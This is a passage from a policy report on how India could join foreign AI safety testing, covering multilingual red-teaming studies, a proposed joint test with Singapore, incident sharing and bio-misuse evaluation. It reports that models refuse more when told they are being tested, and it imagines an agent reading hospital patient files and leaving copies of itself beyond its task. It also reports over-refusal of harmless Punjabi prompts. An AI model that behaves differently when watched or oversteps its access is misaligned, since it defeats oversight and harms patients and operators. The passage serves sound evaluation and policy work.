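Singapore is the partner with the most relevant experience. In September 2024 it signed a memorandum with India on digital technology, including AI. A few months later, its technology regulator and Humane Intelligence ran a single red-teaming exercise for the Asia-Pacific that included participants from India. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes how partner institutes developed a method for finding harms specific to a language or culture, which other governments could reuse.

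The American developers have spent more on Indian customers than on Indian safety research. Google promised a million dollars in 2022 for the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras. OpenAI has offered training through the IndiaAI Mission and built IndQA, a benchmark of 2,278 questions in 12 languages that tests knowledge of Indian culture, not safety. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in 2026. Its most important safety arrangement with India is Project Glasswing, but IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported in July that India was still negotiating with Washington for access.

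### Do safeguards weaken in Indian languages?

India's most obvious contribution to joint testing is people who speak its languages. How much this helps depends on whether models behave worse in those languages, which several teams have measured.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes the simplest test. The researchers gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages. A second model labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

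Governments have run larger tests together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models in ten languages, including Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that gave AI agents 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of private data, this time with Hindi as well. No Indian institution took part in either exercise. Canada supplied the Telugu section of the first, and Singapore supplied the Hindi section of the second.

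Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, asked whether such tests can be trusted. The team, at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani, gave four open models harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, sometimes preceded by a note that the conversation was a scored safety test.

| Test | Measure | English | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|
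| *A Translational Note* | Unsafe answers out of 75 | 0 | Hindi 7, Bengali 8 |
| Vij and colleagues | Share of acceptable answers | Baseline | Telugu within about 10–15% of English |
| Seah and colleagues | Share of tasks that agents handled safely | About 40% | Hindi about 37% |
| Garg and colleagues | Rise in refusals when the model knows it is a test | 10.6 points | 14.4 points on average |

The gap is real but modest. In the smallest test, all seven requests that got different results in English and Hindi went wrong in Hindi. If language made no difference, that would happen by chance once in 128 tries. But a small automatic judge assigned the labels, and it may be worse at Hindi. The three-point gap in the agents' results amounts to about five tasks, too few to rely on, and agents could also fail by doing a harmless task badly.

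For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. A model's answers to a prompt got the same safety label in all 12 languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. This is a very strict standard, because even if each of the other 11 translations independently matched the first 85 per cent of the time, all 12 would agree in only 17 per cent of cases (0.85¹¹). The choice of model mattered more. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 1 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 2.6 per cent, while the small, older Qwen 1.5 gave them half the time.

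Models are not always less safe in Indian languages. Gemma 3, one of the models Garg tested, refused 93 per cent of harmful requests in Kannada when the prompts gave no warning of a test. Some models refuse too often. A version of Mistral, for example, refused 61.6 per cent of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

Garg and colleagues' result matters most for policy. Without the warning, the models refused harmful requests less often in the Indian languages than in English, and the warning closed the gap. A model that recognises a test can therefore look equally safe in Hindi and English while refusing harmful requests less often in Hindi during ordinary use. The experiment used explicit notes, so it does not show how often models recognise a test unaided.

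None of these teams tested the frontier models of late 2026, and their prompts were mostly about crime, privacy and hatred. It is still unclear whether the strongest current models give more help with a pathogen in Odia than in English.

### Four forms of cooperation

| Form | What India gives | What India gets | Who could sign | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests in Indian languages | Native speakers, original prompts, idle chips | Methods, access to models, a share in setting standards | The IndiaAI Safety Institute and a foreign institute | The Indian institute still lacks a formal constitution |
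| Early access for defenders | Software to examine and engineers to repair it | Scans by a new model before its general release | CERT-In, the model's developer and the US Commerce Department | Another American order like the one in June |
| Shared incident reports | Evidence from affected Indian organisations | Prompt warning that a foreign agent has entered an Indian system | CERT-In and its foreign counterparts | Developers' fear of lawsuits |
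| Work against AI-assisted biological weapons | Specialists in infectious disease and checks on Indian DNA suppliers | Test methods and restricted results | The Department of Biotechnology, with clearance from the National Security Council Secretariat | Secrecy and suspicion of foreign pathogen research |

To give Indian defenders early access to a strong hacking model, the two countries would have to agree on where to keep the model and the software it scans. The US government would be reluctant to let the model run on Indian computers, and Indian agencies would be equally reluctant to send a power grid's control software to computers in California. The partners could begin by scanning open-source components that banks and grid operators everywhere use, and products that Indian companies already sell abroad, such as Infosys's banking software. The software's owner would see each flaw first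 and have a set period to repair it. The agreement should also allow scans already under way to finish if American policy changes.

Banks should go first because they have a regulator that can order repairs. *A Tech Policy Planning Guide for India* (Bhandari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that finance was almost the only sector with its own cybersecurity rules. Grid operators need more lead time than banks, since an engineer may have to wait for a planned shutdown before updating a substation.

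Incident sharing can build on existing channels. CERT-In belongs to FIRST, the worldwide association of incident response teams, and signed a memorandum with its American counterpart in 2017. These channels lack a reporting form suited to AI. A useful report would identify the model, the task its operators gave it, what it did beyond that task, and whether it left copies of itself behind.

Suppose a Californian developer finds that one of its agents has read patient files at a hospital in Pune. The developer would tell the American agency, which would pass the report to CERT-In within, say, 72 hours. CERT-In would alert the hospital and send back the hospital's logs, which might show that the agent did more than the developer knew. The deadline has to run from when the developer discovers the breach, because the Indian victims in the October 2026 cases had noticed nothing.

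Developers will fear that an incident report could become evidence in court. The agencies could keep the report confidential without giving the company immunity for the harm it describes. India exempted CERT-In from the right-to-information law in 2023, which may reassure foreign partners but keeps information from Indian citizens. An annual public count of incidents, by type and severity, would partly make up for that.

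The biological work needs the most care. The main question is how much more a model helps a novice than a search engine does. Testers can measure this without handling dangerous organisms by giving two similar groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory tasks, letting only one group use the model, and comparing success rates. Indian virologists and microbiologists could help choose tasks that resemble the difficult steps in making a weapon.

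A related project would test how well companies that make DNA to order screen what they are asked to make. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI could redesign the genes for known toxins so that the companies' screening software missed many of them. The researchers worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing, and an outside body now controls access to the sensitive data. Indian suppliers could run the same test under the same restrictions.

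Indian suspicion of foreign pathogen research is a serious obstacle to cooperation. In 2020 the Indian government investigated a study of bats in Nagaland that the US Defense Department had helped fund and whose authors included two scientists from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A joint project would have a better chance if no samples crossed a border and an Indian body led the laboratory work. Indian officials have some practice in sharing information about pathogens, since in 2018 India joined the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on pathogens and laboratory equipment.

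### A joint test from first contact to publication

Singapore would be a sensible first partner for the IndiaAI Safety Institute. It led the language tests, its testing software is open source, and officials who suspect a Western agenda would find Singapore easier to accept than a Western partner. The whole exercise could take about nine months.

In the first month, the head of the IndiaAI Mission writes to the Singaporean institute to ask whether models refuse fewer harmful requests in Indian languages when they have no sign that someone is testing them. The Mission can do this before the government formally sets up India's own institute. The two sides then draft a short annex to the 2024 memorandum and add it once the foreign ministry has checked the draft.

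*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the three published joint tests by the international network of safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling answers to writing tasks about fraud and phishing, and its staff co-authored the agents study, but there is no record that Kenya ran a model itself. A country in that position supplies the content of a test without learning how to repeat it. India should therefore insist on running the models on its own chips, helping to set the scoring rules, and publishing its results without needing anyone's permission. Japan and Australia set a precedent for the first demand by running their own versions of the language tests.

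Indian speakers should spend months three and four writing prompts from scratch. In the earlier exercise, some Telugu prompts were translations of English translations of Japanese originals, and one model rendered a Japanese pupil's name as something about a bank. One native speaker did all the Telugu labelling. One of the models answered more than 75 per cent of the Telugu prompts in English.

The number of prompts follows from the size of gap the testers want to detect. If a model gives unsafe answers to a share p₁ of requests in one language and p₂ in another, they need roughly

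n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts in each. The factor 7.84 gives them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. To tell 5 per cent from 10 per cent they need about 430, so 500 would be a reasonable target. The smallest of the published tests had 75.

In month five both institutes run the test on one of Sarvam's models, a strong foreign open model, and a closed frontier model accessed through its developer's ordinary paid service. They give each model every prompt in six languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Telugu, Odia and Santali), twice in each language, once plainly and once with a note that this is a safety test. The 500 prompts therefore produce 500 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 18,000 answers.

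Native speakers read the answers in months six and seven. An AI judge can help, but Vij and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with people on 15 per cent of Telugu answers, often because it accepted harmful instructions that followed a polite warning. With two readers per language, each reading 3,000 answers at 40 an hour, the job would take twelve people 75 hours each, or about two working weeks. The readers should not see the judge's verdicts or know which answers came with the note.

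The developers get the results in month eight. They may correct errors and fix their models, but they cannot veto publication. In month nine the institutes publish the scores, the method and a sample of harmless prompts, but withhold any prompts that still produce dangerous answers. If the two governments disagree about what a result means, each publishes its own interpretation.

A test of this size would give the Indian institute a record of finished work, the best argument for admission to the network and for a later, restricted test of dangerous abilities. It would not show whether a model can help with a pathogen.

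### Obstacles and replies

Indian security bodies guard their information closely, and a foreign partner may ask for more than they are willing to share. The language test avoids this problem almost entirely because it requires no state secrets. In the other three forms of cooperation, the partners can publish a summary and keep sensitive details in a restricted annex, as companies and governments already do with software flaws.

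Split authority is a harder problem. A British official with evidence about a dangerous model might not know whether to call MeitY, the security bodies or the foreign ministry. Merging these bodies would take years and provoke disputes. The National Security Council Secretariat could more quickly appoint one officer as the contact for foreign institutes, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days for clearing each project.

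The distrust of foreign agendas that Chaudhuri found in 2024 has some basis. In October 2026, experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) were still urging India to write its own rules. Kenya's experience suggests that a partner can be welcome and still have little control. Equal rights to run the test and publish the result would do more to address this than assurances of good faith. Including an Indian model would also help, by making the exercise look less like a foreign inspection or a trade barrier.

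India has too few trained testers partly because there is too little paid work for them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that "capacity follows funded demand", and the Pilani study supports this. In that study, nine researchers at one Indian institute produced and published 47,880 labelled answers. They tested only mid-sized open models because of "resource constraints", although India's public computing scheme had thousands of idle chips. Funding would build capacity more slowly in biological testing, because a virologist with a security clearance and AI experience takes years to train. Foreign institutes could help by taking Indian specialists on secondment.

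No arrangement fully removes the danger that Washington will use access to models as leverage. Work on open models needs no American permission and can start at once. For closed models, India could ask for a written promise that its testers can finish any test or scan they have begun, and for notice before any later cutoff. Washington could still break the promise by invoking national security, but it would then lose the Indian results. That gives India a little leverage, and more if its testers find flaws nobody else has found.

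### Access or extinction

Indian officials would probably listen politely to a foreign institute that opened with the risk of human extinction, but not sign an agreement with it. Negotiators of the 2023 GPAI declaration told Chaudhuri that access to computing power was at least as important as safety and risks. Vaishnaw has tied AI safety to inclusion and institutional readiness. Even Waslekar, who fears extinction, combined his proposed cap on computing power with a shared laboratory and training centres. An offer of models to test, computing time, training and a share in writing the standards would address what Indian officials say they lack.

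The case against mentioning the gravest dangers has weakened since the finance minister's speech in September 2026 and CERT-In's advisory in October. Officials who would dismiss a forecast of extinction may well discuss an AI agent in an Indian company's records.

If cooperation is framed around access, the partners could spend years measuring whether chatbots are fair and fluent in Tamil, count trained staff and subsidised chips as success, and never test whether models deceive people or help them make weapons. The New Delhi declaration shows how easily this happens. An offer of access also gives India no reason to support a slowdown in frontier AI development, and may give it a reason to object, since a slowdown would mean fewer new models to share.

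The partners can limit the first of these problems by writing tests for severe risks into the agreement. For example, they could reserve a third of the testing budget for tests of biological misuse, hacking and evasion of oversight, and release each year's computing time only after both sides have completed those tests. India signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which listed the same dangers, so a foreign partner could cite India's commitments without asking it to accept any estimate of the odds of extinction.
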